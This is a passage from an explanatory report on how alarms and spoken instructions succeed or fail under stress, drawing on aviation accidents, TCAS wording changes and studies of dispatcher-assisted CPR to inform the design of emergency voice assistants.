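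The captain flew the aircraft while the first officer started on the procedures. The crew told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50. One procedure began with monitoring the overheating engine for 30 seconds. During that time a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the screen went back to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second count.

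While the pilots worked through the messages, they missed other information. Cabin crew could see wing damage and leaking fuel, but the pilots didn't respond when the crew called. The airline told the pilots it was receiving multiple failure reports from the aircraft, but they had time only to acknowledge the message. The second officer eventually went into the cabin to look. A passenger who was also a pilot for the airline showed him the leak on the seat-back screens, which showed the view from a tail camera.

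Some of the messages were also misleading because of damaged wiring. The crew followed an on-screen instruction to shut down one of the two hydraulic systems, whose fluid level appeared to be falling, and lost the use of more of the aircraft's control surfaces. Investigators later found that the system hadn't lost any fluid. The crew were more sceptical of the fuel messages. They doubted that the fuel system was intact, so they chose not to transfer any more fuel between tanks.

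The crew landed safely about an hour and three quarters after the engine failed. They deserve more credit for that than the alerts do, and there were unusually many of them. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two senior captains who were there for a check flight.

The landing also showed that a fixed rule for inhibiting alerts, though sensible on a normal landing, could hide important information on an abnormal one. One set of brakes had lost pressure, but the rule for that phase of flight held back the alert. The crew had already allowed for reduced braking, so the missing message may have made no difference, and the aircraft stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway.

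The FAA guidance recommends umbrella messages, which replace several alerts that share a cause. For example, when an engine shuts down, the crew sees one message about the engine instead of separate ones about its generator, its hydraulic pump and the air it supplies. This should prevent many smaller bursts of alerts. But engineers have to foresee each combination of failures, and they can't easily predict what a piece of turbine will cut if it goes through a wing.

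### Air France 447: an alarm that stopped at the wrong time

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose.

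A voice warning repeated "stall" continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It stopped because the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat their readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning depends on those readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning again.

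The BEA thinks it was already too late to save the aircraft when the warning began to come and go. The fault therefore probably didn't cause the crash, but it made the situation harder to understand for the captain, who had just returned from a rest.

Under the FAA's current rule, an alert must stop when the problem ends, so pilots have good reason to take silence as a sign that the problem is over. On this flight, the alert stopped only because the computers had rejected their data as unreliable. An assistant could mislead someone in the same way. If the daughter puts the phone in her pocket and the assistant can no longer hear her father's snoring breaths, it shouldn't go quiet as though he had recovered. It could say "I can't hear him. Is he breathing?"

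### Did the crew hear it?

The crew never mentioned the long stall warning, and the BEA can't rule out that they failed to identify it. Another alert, which signals that an aircraft has left its chosen altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long warning began. One of the pilots pressed the lit caution button, possibly to silence that alert, but only the unlit warning button beside it would have stopped the noise. The second pilot was also calling the captain repeatedly, and the BEA suggests that waiting anxiously for him left less attention for the stall warning. This fits the public-speaking experiment described earlier, in which stressed people became better at shutting out sound.

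But the pilot at the controls may have heard the warning and not believed it. He set full thrust, which is part of the response to an approaching stall. He also said he had the impression they "have speed", and the guidance bars on his display indicated that he should keep the nose up. Two very short stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected could have seemed like false alarms. In similar incidents, almost all the crews who heard the stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant.

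The two explanations call for different remedies. A pilot who doesn't hear an alarm might notice a light or a vibration. One who hears it but thinks it's wrong needs evidence, and here the screens offered none specific to the stall. The BEA recommended that regulators consider an instrument that shows the wing's angle directly. An assistant faces the same choice with a daughter who doesn't start compressions. Repeating the instruction louder may help if she missed it, but if she thinks he has only fainted, "he isn't breathing normally" may work better.

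The crew also received no message that the speed readings were inconsistent, although the computers had detected this. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and never connected them with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

### The 737 MAX: testing the fault without the noise

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing's angle was too steep. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each plane triggered MCAS on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had judged the danger.

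Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the tail surface move as MCAS would move it. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw a wheel beside them turn. The tests left out the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. As FAA guidance allowed, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and act immediately, so it rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

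None of the crews responded as assumed. On the first fatal flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same faulty readings. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They landed safely.

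That earlier flight shows that the right response was possible despite the alerts. Recognizing the fault also wasn't the only difficulty. The crew of the second fatal flight apparently used the cutout switches too, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the motor was evidently back on shortly before the crash. The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports, which can't show how much the extra alerts contributed. Its criticism of the tests still holds, because how pilots react to one clear fault is poor evidence of how they would react to the same fault among several alarms.

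The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure. For an emergency-call assistant, this means testing its instructions with a dispatcher talking, a television on and a relative shouting in the background, because a volunteer who follows an instruction in a quiet room shows only that the words are clear.

### Could an assistant sort out the alarms?

The NTSB also called for tools that direct pilots to the most important action when several alerts appear together. A language model might do part of this by condensing a screen of messages into a probable cause and a next step. Unlike an umbrella message, its summary wouldn't require an engineer to have foreseen that combination of alerts.

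On Qantas 32, a model reading the cockpit screen would have received the same false readings as the crew, and might have recommended the same hydraulic shutdown more persuasively. The crew were sceptical of the fuel messages because of contradictions that a fluent summary could have removed. So an assistant should probably show which readings support its diagnosis and which don't, at least when the crew has time to look.

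An assistant might do better with a smaller task. While the pilots were busy, it could have taken the cabin crew's call and passed on "fuel leaking from the left wing" at the next breakpoint. This would have given the pilots information they lacked, from people who could see the damage, without requiring the assistant to diagnose anything. An assistant could similarly help a dispatcher who is busy with one caller by passing on a second caller's report that the house has a locked gate.

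On Air France 447, another voice in the cockpit might have made things worse. Any cockpit assistant would have to rank its messages among the other alerts, wait while a more urgent one sounds, and show most of its information on the screen.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Cockpits have few alerts, and manufacturers decide the wording of each one before the aircraft flies. The FAA guidance expects manufacturers to evaluate alerts individually and in combination, with pilots of varied backgrounds. Checklists or basic training normally cover how to respond. "Pull up" can be just two words because every pilot already knows what it means, how urgent it is and what to do.

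The daughter knows none of this about an assistant. She has never heard its voice and can't tell whether it speaks only in emergencies or comments on everything. It may also compose an untested sentence for a situation nobody foresaw. A designer can partly address this by fixing the wording of the most urgent instructions and letting the model choose only which to use and when. The wording would then be predictable, but the model could still choose the wrong instruction or the wrong moment.

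Training doesn't guarantee a correct response either. The two co-pilots on Air France 447 had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and expecting the warning. They didn't respond correctly when the stall warning surprised them at night and at high altitude. A designer should expect even less from a caller with no training.

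## What wording gets a stressed person to act?

An untrained emergency caller has only the dispatcher's words to act on, and some wordings seem to work much better than others. In *'We're going to do CPR'*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) studied 424 Australian emergency calls in which the dispatcher had recognized a cardiac arrest and the caller was with the patient. The next step was dispatcher-assisted CPR, in which the dispatcher talks the caller through chest compressions.

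| How the dispatcher introduced CPR | Callers who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |
| "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |

The first two use directive wording, which states what will or must happen instead of asking whether the person wants it. A question makes the daughter decide when she has little working memory to spare, and it implies that "no" is a reasonable answer. "We are going to" removes that decision and makes it clear that she won't be doing it alone.

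### Did the words cause the agreement?

Nobody assigned the wording at random, so dispatchers may have chosen their words to suit the caller. A dispatcher who hears doubt in someone's voice might ask, "Do you want to?"

Directive wording may look more effective than it is if dispatchers use it mostly with callers who are already willing. Suppose wording has no effect, and 95% of willing callers and 45% of reluctant ones agree however the dispatcher puts it. With 100 callers of each kind, dispatchers say "we are going to" to 90 willing callers and 10 reluctant ones, and "do you want to?" to the rest. Then 90% of those who hear "we are going to" will agree, compared with 50% of those who hear "do you want to?", a 40-point difference that the wording didn't cause. Better dispatchers may also prefer directive wording and handle the rest of the call better, which would make the wording look more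 effective too.

For sorting alone to explain the actual gap of 54 points, dispatchers would have had to sort callers very accurately after a short conversation, so wording probably explains part of it. But a service that switched every dispatcher to "we are going to" shouldn't expect 97% of callers to agree. People may also find it easier to refuse a machine than a human dispatcher.

Another analysis, of 188 calls, compared two wordings of the question that opens many of them. Callers were more likely to give a brief report when asked "what's happened", and tended to tell a story when asked "what happened". Reports took 9 seconds and stories took 18, and call-takers sent the ambulance about eight seconds sooner after a report. The caller's mood is a less likely explanation here, because call-takers ask the question before they know much about the caller.

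*Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) cites CPR refusal rates between 23.5% and 50.3% and attributes them to physical, emotional and language barriers. Better wording might persuade callers who believe that only professionals can help, but it won't help those who can't move the patient. In the Australian calls, 25 of the 66 callers who initially declined agreed after the dispatcher tried again.

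### One action at a time

Once the daughter has agreed, she has to carry out instructions she has never heard before. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simpler instructions help. The researchers randomly assigned 42 Thai university students with no CPR training to follow one of two scripts on a manikin during a simulated call. Thailand's standard script has 21 steps. The simplified one had 16, each a short command for a single action. It also stressed key words, left out explanations and added encouragement.

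| | Standard script | Simplified script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest recognized within 60 seconds | 47.6% | 90.5% |
| Median time to recognition | 74 s | 52 s |
| Median time to first compression | 260 s | 188 s |
| Median mental effort, on a scale of 1 to 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Pressed at least 5 cm deep | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Pressed 100–120 times a minute | 2 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The students who heard the simplified script found it easier to follow. Their median time to first compression was also 72 seconds shorter, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.217). A gain of that size would matter a great deal, but 42 people are too few to tell whether it is real. Even with the simplified script, more than two minutes passed between recognition and the first compression.

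The trial can't show which changes helped. The simplified script left out address checks and some safety questions, which may be why the students reached the questions about the patient sooner. Tippayanate and colleagues dropped the address to concentrate on CPR, but on a real call somebody has to confirm it. An assistant could perhaps save the time more safely by checking the address against the phone's location while the dispatcher asks about breathing. The paper also reports a P value for compression depth even though both groups had identical results, so its other statistics deserve some caution.

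Some evidence from real calls supports simplification. In a Japanese study included by Imbriaco and colleagues, dispatcher-assisted CPR was more common under later guidelines that dropped the "look, listen and feel" check for breathing and asked untrained callers to give chest compressions only. However, other things may also have changed between the two periods.

Simple words did not get the students to press properly. *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* (Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from a pilot study in Spain. Six untrained volunteers called the emergency number from home about a manikin, and the dispatchers didn't know that the calls were simulated. All six volunteers laid the manikin on its back and kept their arms straight. Only two pressed deep enough and only two kept to the right speed, although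 dispatchers had told five of the six what it was.

Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern makes sense. The daughter can see whether her arms are straight, but not whether she is pressing five centimetres down, and she can't time 110 compressions a minute in her head. An assistant can solve the timing problem by counting aloud at the right speed. For depth, it could say "push as hard as you can" and correct her posture. Many of the Thai students knelt too close or put their hands too low, and the researchers suggest telling people to kneel beside the chest, keep their arms vertical and bend from the hips.

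### When the voice pauses

Most of the Thai students stopped chest compressions when the dispatcher paused, and they tended to wait for confirmation before acting. Tippayanate and colleagues noticed this in videos and field notes but didn't count how often it happened. In the Spanish pilot, compressions also stopped at some point in four of the six calls.

This is a serious problem for an assistant built on a language model, which may need a second or two to compose its next sentence. If the daughter stops pressing each time, the assistant's corrections could do more harm than good. A separate, simple program on the phone should therefore do the counting, so that the count continues while the model is working or the connection is poor. Corrections can replace a number or two in the count ("harder, two, three, four"). If the assistant has to stop to let the dispatcher speak, its last words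 should be "keep pushing".

Only one voice should count, because two slightly different rhythms would be worse than either one alone. If the dispatcher is already counting, the assistant should leave it to them.

### From "adjust" to "level off"

A short command can still fail if it doesn't name the action. TCAS, the collision avoidance system described earlier, used to announce "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". This always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. A display showed the permitted speed, but the announcement didn't specify whether to speed up or slow down.

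EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from Europe's air traffic organization, reports numerous cases in which pilots mistakenly increased their vertical speed. In its worked example, an aircraft is changing height at 2,500 feet a minute when TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, tells the pilot to slow to 1,000. The pilot speeds up to 4,500, and the aircraft passes within about 350 feet of another. Pilots have also misinterpreted "Monitor vertical speed" and "Maintain vertical speed, maintain", according to *Misinterpretation of TCAS RA Aural Annunciation Messages*.

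In the next version of TCAS, the designers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which changed the task as well as the words. The old instruction had four possible target vertical speeds. The new one always means zero, which two words can express, and pilots already level off on every flight.

*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009) tested the new version on millions of simulated encounters, many of them designed to be difficult. The new instruction prevented 60 near collisions and caused 17. But the simulated pilots either obeyed perfectly or did nothing. None did the opposite of what TCAS intended, which was the mistake that had prompted the change, so the simulations tested the new manoeuvre but not the new wording.

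In records of real flights, pilots followed "level off" better than any other TCAS instruction, according to *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). Compliance with the instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, and up to 22% of pilots did the opposite. "Climb, climb" is also clear, so clear wording can't fully explain the difference. TCAS often issues "level off" when an aircraft is rapidly approaching its assigned height, where the pilot was about to level off anyway. People probably find it easier to obey an instruction that fits their existing plan.

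Some pilots also overreacted to the new phrase. The ACAS II Bulletin's *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014) describes pilots who switched from climbing to descending, or the reverse, instead of leveling off. This could have brought them into conflict with other aircraft. The bulletin's remedy was more training, which a caller can't be given.

On an emergency call, "adjust", "check" and "support" have the same weakness as the old TCAS phrase. If told "Adjust your hands", the daughter could move them in any direction. "Move your hands up to the middle of his chest" gives her a direction and a place to stop.

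### Telling people what to do, or what is wrong

An assistant can describe the problem and let the person choose what to do, rather than give a command. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches. On most of these, ice built up on the wings or the tail, which call for different responses. Nine pilots had no help, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending what to do.

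The advice was right only 70% of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the pilots stalled, with the two displays combined:

| Advice | Stalls |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

By these figures, pilots whose advice was right 70% of the time would stall about 39% of the time, which is worse than with no advice. The advice would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the results without it. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots who trusted a more accurate system would probably check it less and suffer more from its mistakes.

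Wrong advice did the most damage when it was a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be better in dangerous work unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest that a command may still be better when a pilot must act immediately, even at some risk of a wrong action. They suggest that a status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very harmful.

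By this reasoning, the daughter needs a command, since she has no time and needless compressions do comparatively little harm. The dispatcher can compare a description with what the caller is saying. A description is even more appropriate for a doctor choosing between two drugs, since the wrong one could kill the patient.

### Softened speech

People tend to soften what they say to their superiors. Linguists measured this in transcripts of eight aviation accidents and 14 simulator sessions. Crew members' suggestions to the captain and attempts to raise a new topic failed more often when softened than when direct. As with the emergency calls, the speakers chose their own words, and they may have softened the suggestions they were least sure of.

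In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 pilots from US airlines descriptions of another pilot's mistake, such as flying towards a storm, and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right". First officers, who are junior to captains, mostly hinted, as in "That return at 25 miles looks mean" (a return is an echo on the weather radar). When the risk was high, statements like "I think we need to deviate right about now" rose from 4% to 16% of first officers' requests, but hints were still their most common choice.

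The researchers then asked 63 pilots how well each kind of remark would work on them. Captains and first officers both rated "we need to" above a command, even when the risk was high. They also gave higher ratings to remarks that included a reason, and found them no less direct.

These results are compatible with the transcripts, because "we need to turn right" names the action as plainly as a command does, rather than hinting at it, and doesn't rely on rank. However, Fischer and Orasanu asked the pilots to consider whether a remark would maintain a good atmosphere in the crew, as well as whether it suited the problem. The ratings partly measure what pilots like to hear from colleagues, whereas the daughter has no working relationship with the assistant to protect.

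Language models often soften their suggestions, as first officers do. A busy dispatcher could easily overlook "You may want to consider checking his breathing." A clearer version is "We need to check his breathing because the caller says he's snoring," which also includes a reason the dispatcher can judge.

### Polite and impatient machines

An assistant can be direct and still be polite. In one experiment, people diagnosed faults in aircraft engines with advice from an automated system, which varied in how reliable it was and in whether it was patient or interrupted and hurried its users. Interrupting and hurrying people cancelled out some of the benefit of reliable advice, and people worked more efficiently with a less reliable system if it was patient. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) describes earlier research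 as finding that politeness benefits performance, trust and confidence, especially with technology that seems human, as a voice assistant does.

In the engine experiment, good manners were mostly a matter of timing, so an assistant can have them without saying "please" or "if you don't mind". On an emergency call, good timing means letting the daughter finish placing her hands before telling her to push. It would be impatient to repeat "start compressions" while she is still rolling her father onto his back.

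If courtesy makes people trust a system more, it will do so even when the system is wrong. A caller could follow a bad instruction for longer if the voice giving it is warm and patient than if it is curt.

### Errors and consent

Directive wording can make a mistaken instruction more persuasive. An assistant may be right to speak even when a cardiac arrest is unlikely, but the daughter can't tell from "We are going to do CPR" that the assistant has doubts. The icing experiment suggests that people can get into serious trouble by following wrong commands.

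One reply is that the assistant can ask first when the evidence is weak, as in the earlier calculation, but keep the wording firm. "Look at his chest. Is it moving?" is just as firm as "we're going to do CPR" and does almost no harm if his heart is beating. The assistant could save the CPR instruction for when the answer makes an arrest likely. Giving a reason also helps the listener catch a mistake. If the assistant says "he isn't breathing normally" but the father has just asked for a glass of water, the daughter can correct it. Fischer and Orasanu make a similar point about crews, whose members can check a colleague's understanding of the problem when they hear the reason for a request.

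Neither reply helps when the instruction itself is wrong and the listener can't tell. The daughter doesn't know where her hands should go, so steps like hand placement most need fixed wording, like the wording used in a cockpit.

The objection about consent is harder to answer, because "We are going to do CPR" treats the decision as already made and may work because frightened people find it hard to object. Some callers have good reasons to refuse, such as a bad back, a room filling with smoke or a father who had asked not to be resuscitated. Of the 25 Australian callers who changed their minds, some may have felt reassured and others worn down, but the figures don't show how many felt each way.

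But "do you want to?" also influences the caller, because it suggests that CPR is optional. She may say no because she thinks she would do it badly, not because she objects to it. Her father can't say what he wants, and Imbriaco and colleagues estimate that each minute without CPR lowers his chance of survival by 7–10%. She can still refuse a direct instruction. If she does, the assistant should ask what is stopping her. If she is afraid of hurting him, it can address that fear. If the room is full of smoke, it should tell her to get out.

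The case for directive wording is weaker when the listener bears the risk herself. Someone trapped in a car may know that her leg is broken when the assistant doesn't, and an assistant that says "we're going to climb out" could injure her further. This phrasing would also work well for selling things, which is another reason to restrict it to a short list of emergency instructions.

### Rewriting a long answer

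Suppose the daughter tells a general-purpose assistant that her father has collapsed and isn't breathing normally. A typical answer might be:

> I'm so sorry, this must be terrifying. Based on what you're describing, your father may be in cardiac arrest, although I can't diagnose him. If you feel comfortable, you might want to consider starting CPR. To do this, place the heel of one hand on the centre of his chest, put your other hand on top, and compress to a depth of 5 to 6 cm at a rate of 100 to 120 per minute, allowing full recoil each time. If there's a defibrillator nearby, it's also a good idea to have someone fetch it. Would you like me to guide you through it?

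Most of this is accurate, and it would be acceptable on a screen in a first-aid class. But it takes about half a minute to say aloud, and the first 11 seconds contain nothing the daughter can do with her hands.

The version below assumes that an ambulance is on its way and that the dispatch service has put the assistant in charge of the instructions. The assistant gives each step after the daughter has finished the previous one.

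| Spoken step | What changed, and why |
| --- | --- |
| "He isn't breathing normally. We're going to do CPR." | A reason and a directive statement replace the sympathy, the disclaimer and "if you feel comfortable". |
| "Put the phone on speaker." | This step is new. She needs both hands. |
| "Roll him flat on his back." | The long answer assumed that he was already lying this way. |
| "Kneel beside his chest." | This is new too, because untrained people often kneel in the wrong place. |
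| "Put the heel of one hand in the middle of his chest." | The original sentence contained five instructions. This has one. |
| "Put your other hand on top." | She hears this only when the first hand is in place, so she has nothing to remember. |
| "Keep your arms straight." | She can see whether she is doing it, and it helps her press deeper. |
| "Push down hard, then let his chest come back up." | Plain words replace "compress", "recoil" and a depth she can't measure. |
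| "One, two, three, four…" | The count replaces "100 to 120 per minute" and fills the silence in which she might stop. |
| "Keep going, even if he gasps. Stop if he wakes up." | This is new. She might mistake a gasp for recovery, and she needs to know when the instruction no longer applies. |

Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and a dispatch service would need to check it against its own protocol. It has more steps than the original, but the daughter starts moving within a few seconds and never has to hold more than one action in mind.

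The wording no longer mentions the defibrillator because she is alone and shouldn't leave her father to look for one. A defibrillator still matters, and none of the volunteers in the Spanish pilot used one, so the dispatcher should try to send someone else with one. If the assistant hears another adult in the kitchen, it can briefly interrupt the count to give that person the job: "You by the door, get the defibrillator."

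## How should an assistant respond to fear, panic and distress?

A ten-step script is useful only if the daughter can follow it while she is crying or shouting for help. Recordings of real calls suggest that many distressed callers can. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*, Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023) studied 655 cardiac-arrest calls from the Copenhagen region. In each call, the dispatcher had recognized the arrest, the caller was beside the patient, and nobody had started CPR beforehand. Raters judged 211 callers emotionally stressed. Of these, 62% were crying, 38% were screaming and 49% weren't paying attention because of their distress.

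| | Stressed callers | Other callers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressions began | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| Median time to first compression | 164 s | 146 s |
| Caller reported a barrier to CPR | 58.3% | 43.2% |
| Caller couldn't move the patient | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Dispatcher kept encouraging the caller | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| Caller was a health professional | 2.3% | 33.1% |

Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. The percentages for starting compressions may also be too low for both groups, since they imply an odds ratio of about 1.2, while the paper reports 2.18. The most likely explanation is that raters couldn't tell in many calls whether compressions had begun, and the odds ratio excludes those calls.

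The stressed callers did surprisingly well, matching a group in which one in three was a health professional. Their patients were younger, with a median age of 68.5 compared with 78, which may have made callers and dispatchers more determined. Dispatchers also encouraged stressed callers more and told them more often how fast and how deep to press, which may have made up for the stress. But the raters counted encouragement only if it continued through the call, with phrases such as "you're doing a great job". Dispatchers say that mostly to people who are already pressing, so the compressions may have led to the encouragement rather than the reverse.

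### Where the delay comes from

Calls from stressed and unstressed callers progressed at about the same pace until the instructions began. Dispatchers recognized the cardiac arrest after 73 and 74 seconds, respectively, and started giving instructions after 112 and 119 seconds. The first compression came roughly 52 seconds later for stressed callers and 27 seconds later for unstressed callers, based on the differences between median times.

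*Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state*, an earlier analysis by the same group, reached a different conclusion. Stressed callers took 65 seconds from recognition to the first compression and the others took 38, a clearly significant difference. That analysis covered 894 calls, the same number the later study had before it excluded 239 calls in which CPR was already under way. Judging by the totals, few of those 239 callers could have been stressed, and they had little or no delay, so including them would widen the gap. Stress probably slows people at this step, but by an uncertain amount.

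An assistant might help most here, because the most common barrier was physical. A third of the stressed callers couldn't move the patient, and 59% of them were alone, compared with 38% of the others. If the daughter says she can't move him, the assistant could ask the dispatcher to send a neighbour or a volunteer. Copenhagen already sends nearby volunteers to cardiac arrests.

Distress does stop some people from giving CPR. Imbriaco and colleagues include a Michigan study in which people trained in CPR gave panic as one reason for not using it. *Emotions in telephone calls to emergency medical services involving out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Ngo, Birnie and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 studies and found mixed evidence. In a Taiwanese study, the most distressed callers agreed to CPR less often, but those who went ahead started sooner than calmer callers. In an Australian study of calls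 where the dispatcher recognized the arrest but the patient got no CPR, 20% of callers showed hysteria or panic and 39% showed calm resignation or reluctance. The study had no comparison group of callers who gave CPR, so these figures can't show that either state prevented it. They do suggest that an assistant should listen for resignation and reluctance as well as panic.

*Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a 2021 review, cites one study that found calm callers can falsely reassure dispatchers, and several others that found a caller's distress helped to signal that the patient was critically ill.

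### A score for emotion and cooperation

Dispatch researchers usually measure a caller's state with the emotional content and cooperation score, which has five levels:

| Score | The caller |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Speaks as in normal conversation |
| 2 | Is anxious but cooperative |
| 3 | Is moderately upset but cooperative |
| 4 | Is uncooperative, yells and doesn't listen |
| 5 | Is uncontrollable and hysterical |

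Most callers score low. An American and Canadian study of 6,449 calls, described by Ngo and colleagues, found averages of 1.05 and 1.2 at the two dispatch centres, and only 1.22 and 1.44 for suspected cardiac arrests. In the Taiwanese study, 8% of callers reached level 4 or 5. The Danish figure of 32% is higher mainly because the raters counted anyone who seemed emotionally affected or afraid of the outcome.

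The score assumes that people become less cooperative as they become more upset. A daughter who sobs while pressing hard on her father's chest fits at level 3, but no level describes a son who quietly says it's too late and refuses to try. A single score also can't show how a caller's emotional state changes during the call. The Taiwanese study used the highest level each caller reached, while a Swedish study scored the start and end of the call separately and found that callers had become calmer.

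Tuffley and colleagues planned to use a version of this score, but their five raters disagreed too much about the levels. The team switched to a yes/no judgement of whether the caller was stressed. On a test set of 16 calls, the raters reached a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of raters in two Taiwanese studies reached kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with all five levels, so people can use the full score with moderate success. But these raters could replay a recording, and an assistant on a live call doesn't have time to do that.

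### Can software hear distress?

Software that infers emotion from a voice normally learns from human judgements, so disagreement among raters limits how well anyone can train or test it. In 2021, another Taiwanese team trained a model to pick out callers at levels 4 and 5 from the sound of their voices. Only 25 of the 337 callers were that distressed. According to Ngo and colleagues, the model caught 39% of them, missing about 15, and 73% of the callers it flagged were at those levels. It did about as well with only the first ten seconds of the call.

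Newer systems still recognize emotion poorly in natural speech. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, compared more than a dozen on podcast clips that listeners had sorted into eight emotions. The best systems scored about 0.40 on a measure that averages performance over all eight, where 1 is perfect. Among general-purpose audio language models, which take in sound and answer questions about it, the best scored 0.31 without special training.

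That model scored 0.26 with only a transcript, so most of its performance came from the words and not the voice. If a nurse and a terrified daughter both said "he isn't breathing", such a model might well treat them alike. All six general-purpose models also gave probabilities that were further from the listeners' judgements than a fixed guess based on how common each emotion is, which matters if an assistant uses probabilities to decide whether to speak. These models were fairly small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may do better.

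Detecting emotion from speech is even harder in clinics. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source tools on 65 recordings of patients and relatives. The best two were right 61.5% of the time, but a tool that always answered "neutral" would have been right 58.5% of the time. All three missed nearly every case of fear, sadness and anger. Agreement among the human raters was also low, with a median kappa of 0.23 and an average of 0.08 for fear, hardly better than chance. Five frightened speakers are too few to give a reliable rate for fear, but the study shows how respectable overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect distress.

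Body sensors can mistake physical exertion for stress. In *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect stress from a wristband. They measured how often a model scored a stressed moment higher than an unstressed one, where guessing would achieve 0.5. The models reached about 0.90 on volunteers in a laboratory stress test, but only 0.54 to 0.56 on nurses at work. Nurses walk and lift patients, which also raises the heart rate. Part of the failure may come from the data, since the nurses reported their stress only occasionally and afterwards. An assistant would have the same difficulty with the daughter, whose heart would be racing from the compressions alone.

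Researchers can also make the task easier than the real job. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* (2025) excluded every caller with an ambiguous level of risk, the callers for whom a counsellor would most want a second opinion. In Lee and colleagues' review, none of the 11 studies that developed a model for emergency dispatch tested it on independent data or checked whether its probabilities were accurate.

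An assistant may not need to detect distress, because short instructions, given one at a time, suit a calm caller nearly as well as a frantic one. The Danish dispatchers coached calm callers less on speed and depth, but a calm person is no better at judging a depth of five centimetres. The simplest design gives everyone the same clear steps and encouragement, whatever their emotional state.

### Callers labelled hysterical

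An assistant does need to know whether the caller is managing the next step. Whalen and Zimmerman (1998) made a similar point in *Observations on the display and management of emotion in naturally occurring activities*, a study of 911 calls. They argued that call-takers label someone hysterical when that person can't cooperate in a task the situation requires, and that the people responsible for the situation decide what the task is. An outburst of grief that gets a caller labeled hysterical might pass without comment at a funeral.

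On this account, the label partly describes what the call-taker needs. Suppose the daughter is screaming at her brother to unlock the front door. She seems hysterical to a dispatcher who is asking for her postcode, but she is doing something useful. An assistant that classified her as "level 4, uncooperative" might try to calm her, while one that noted that she hadn't answered the address question could look up the phone's location or ask again in a few seconds.

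An assistant can often tell what a caller is doing more easily than what she is feeling. It can hear whether she has answered a question, is counting aloud, or has a voice that has moved away from the phone. These signals can also mislead, but the assistant can check them by asking. "Have you got him on his back?" is a more useful question than "How are you feeling?"

### Repeating the same words

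*Repetitive Persistence* (Darata, 2021), a training article in the journal of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, describes a technique of the same name that dispatchers learn for callers who don't respond. The dispatcher asks for one action and gives a reason that matters to the caller, as in "Bob, I need you to listen very carefully so we can help your son". If Bob doesn't respond, the dispatcher repeats the sentence with the same words, volume and tone. According to the article, any change sounds like uncertainty, which could convince a frightened caller that the situation is hopeless.

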